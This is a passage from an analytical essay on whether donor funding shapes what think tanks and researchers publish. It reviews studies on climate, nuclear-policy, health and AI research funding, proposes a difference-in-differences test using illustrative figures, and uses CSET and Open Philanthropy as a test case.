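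The growing gap is better evidence of influence than a single snapshot. If the funders had chosen organisations with unusual but stable interests, the gap should have stayed about the same. But Farrell compared funded organisations with unfunded ones, not each organisation before and after its first gift, so the talking points may have attracted the money, as DeSmog concedes. Farrell told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change*, that money goes to groups that are better organised and connected, which is a form of selection. Philanthropy Daily's critic also doubted that ExxonMobil's grants were a good measure of corporate control.

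Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, looked at specific arguments. For 14 conservative think tanks, they compared the share of funding that came from ten central donors with the share of each kind of claim. An institute that got ten percentage points more of its money from those donors typically devoted:

- about four points more of its claims to attacks on climate science and the climate movement;
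- about two points more to claims that warming is unreal, natural or harmless;
- about six points less to claims that climate policies won't work.

These differences cancel out because shares must add up to 100%, so a think tank's policy share could have fallen even if it published no fewer policy papers. Fourteen think tanks are also too few to separate the donors' effect from other differences between the institutes.

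In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas used McGann's ranking to choose 45 leading foreign-policy and defence think tanks, then looked for donors with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. They found that 58% took money from companies that make or maintain such weapons and 91% from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They report that every think tank had at least one such donor, but their figure of 56% for those with both kinds implies that only 93% did, so a few cases are unclear.

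Egeland and Pelopidas did not study an unfunded group, so they can't estimate what the money changed. They also did not measure the content of papers. Their evidence on influence comes from interviews with nine current or former think-tank analysts and four grant managers, who were not selected to be representative.

All but one or two of the analysts admitted to self-censorship. Direct censorship was rarer, but one researcher said management had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future funding. These accounts are the clearest available evidence of avoidance, and almost none of it would have appeared in a count of publications.

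Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that the most important effect of funding is "perspective filtering", in which donors help determine which experts and questions get support. This filtering combines selection with expansion. For example, an analyst may sincerely support nuclear deterrence but have the job because a donor prefers that view.

In health research, Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how companies influence research agendas. The University of Sydney (2018) reported that 19 of the studies showed industry favouring research on products and activities it could sell. Seven others used internal company documents, which showed how industries had promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The remaining ten used surveys and interviews with researchers.

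The internal documents are valuable because they reveal intentions, and the AI dispute has little like them apart from a few emails and grant pages. The review left out studies that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions, so it supports expansion but provides no evidence about steering. It also covered commercial sponsors, whose motives may differ from a foundation's.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of projects with food-industry funding focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. Those figures would be far more informative alongside the same percentages for projects with other funders.

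### Research papers with Big Tech funding

The largest recent study of AI funding covers technical research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, relying mostly on the funding that authors acknowledged. About 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 had industry funding. These industry-funded papers received 304 citations on average, compared with 171 for papers with other funding and 49 for papers with none.

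Gnewuch and Ruas also report that industry-funded papers cite one another more than other papers cite them. This tendency was even stronger among papers with public or non-profit funding and among papers with no funding, so it isn't unique to industry funding. Funding explains little of the variation in citations. They put the share at 13.3%, but that appears to be the correlation of 0.133 written as a percentage. The usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

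The study's closest evidence on whether funding changes what authors write is a comparison of the academic fields that papers cited. Ten fields accounted for 77% of citations in industry-funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones, a small difference that could result from companies choosing to fund certain specialities. The study did not test whether a grant changed an author's subject or conclusions, and it did not cover think-tank papers or sort research by risk.

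Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work, closer to the dispute over present harms, which found that 59% of papers in leading journals on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. The figure doesn't show whether those ties changed what the authors wrote.

### A before-and-after test

A better study would compare institutes that received a grant with similar ones that did not. It would use the same codebook to code each institute's papers for several years before and after the grant. Coders should not know which institute wrote a paper or when, since they might otherwise find the pattern they expect.

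The following figures are invented. They show the share of papers on frontier catastrophic risk.

| Institutes | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Similar institutes without a grant | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Estimated effect of the grant | | | 7 points |

The grantees rose by 15 points, but the other institutes rose by eight with no grant, so the grantees would probably have risen by about eight anyway. Subtracting eight from 15 gives an estimated grant effect of seven points, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Comparing only the grantees before and after would give an estimate of 15.

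The seven-point estimate depends on the assumption that, without the grant, both groups' shares would have risen by the same number of points. If both shares would instead have grown at the same rate, the grantees' share would have doubled from 10% to 20%, as the other institutes' share did, and the effect would be five points. The four shares alone can't show which assumption is right.

The sample would also have to be large. If each of the four percentages came from 200 papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 17 points, so the grant might have had no effect. Ruling out zero would take nearly 400 papers for each percentage, and more in practice, because papers from the same institute tend to resemble one another.

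A funder may support an institute because it notices that the institute is about to take up a subject. The rise in work on that subject after the grant would then look like an effect of the money. Several years of earlier data would help reveal this if the subject's share of the institute's output was already climbing faster than at other institutes, but not if the institute had only just made its plans. The best comparison would be with applicants that the funder nearly chose, though Coefficient Giving would have to provide their names.

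A new director can change an institute's priorities and attract a sympathetic donor at the same time. Jason Matheny was already running RAND when Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift in April 2023, so a change in RAND's papers after that date could be due to him, the money or both. But a study shouldn't simply exclude papers by new staff, because papers by people hired with a grant are part of the grant's effect.

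Fellowships also complicate the comparison. Brookings is large and established, like RAND, but it has hosted Horizon fellows, which makes it less suitable for comparison. A researcher would need to record such placements along with grants.

News may also change what think tanks write. ChatGPT appeared only five months before that first gift to RAND, and four months after Coefficient Giving's main grant to CNAS. The comparison group removes the effect of news only if both groups respond to it equally. If AI agents break into a company, an institute that works on cybersecurity will probably write more about it than one that works on schools, whoever funds them. Coan and colleagues found a strong response to events in climate policy. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives passed a major climate bill, the claim that climate policies are harmful made up more than 40% of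 the think tanks' claims.

Institutes without grants may also copy the grantees or take up the subject in the hope of getting money. Their share would then rise because of the funder, and the test would underestimate the funder's influence. Egeland and Pelopidas similarly think that donors have shaped the nuclear policy debate even for institutes that refuse their money.

The test doesn't work for institutes created by a grant, because they have no papers from before the grant. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* gives the example of IAPS, which started with money from the research group Rethink Priorities, itself an Open Philanthropy grantee. It contrasts IAPS with Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder said he was paying for it himself. For new institutes like these, a researcher can ask only how much they added to the literature.

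### CSET as a test case

CSET has the same problem, since Open Philanthropy funded its launch in 2019. It is often the first example in arguments about the funder's influence, but its publications don't fit the simplest version of the charge, that think tanks write about the risks their funders worry about. Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophe and paid for most of CSET's early work, which was largely about China, talent and chips.

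This is good evidence that a donor's main concern does not automatically become an institute's main subject. It also fits CSET's claim that it chooses its own projects.

CSET's focus on security is not good evidence that the money had no influence. Open Philanthropy said at the start that it wanted to inform national-security officials, so a centre that writes about security is roughly what it set out to fund. The grant may have greatly expanded research on Chinese technology, a category that Politico's critics weren't discussing. CSET's staff may also have raised the funder's concerns outside its reports. Politico reported that CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to Congress about AI's long-term risks, which wouldn't appear in a count of the centre's reports.

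A list of subjects also doesn't show what CSET's researchers avoided. Long grants for general support probably reduce the pressure, since a donor can't easily withdraw them. One analyst whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed found this security reassuring. But the pressure could return as renewal approaches. CSET's recent history may be more informative than its early years. Coefficient Giving was not among its donors in 2025, yet CSET planned more work on the most advanced AI for 2026. If that work appears without new money from Coefficient Giving, it will suggest that CSET's researchers wanted to do it.

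Whether CSET seems to follow its funder also depends on the codebook. For example, coders who classify 20 papers from a similar institute by stated harm might put 12 under national security, six under competitiveness and two, or 10%, under frontier catastrophic risk, the funder's main concern. If five of the national-security papers recommend tracking exported chips, coders using another codebook might count those as frontier catastrophic risk, because chip controls could also limit who can obtain dangerous systems. The share would then be 35%, and the institute would seem to follow its funder closely.

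A coder who knows that the funder cares about catastrophe may be more likely to read that concern into a paper on chip smuggling. The result would then partly reflect the belief it was supposed to test. This is another reason to hide the names of institutes and donors from coders.
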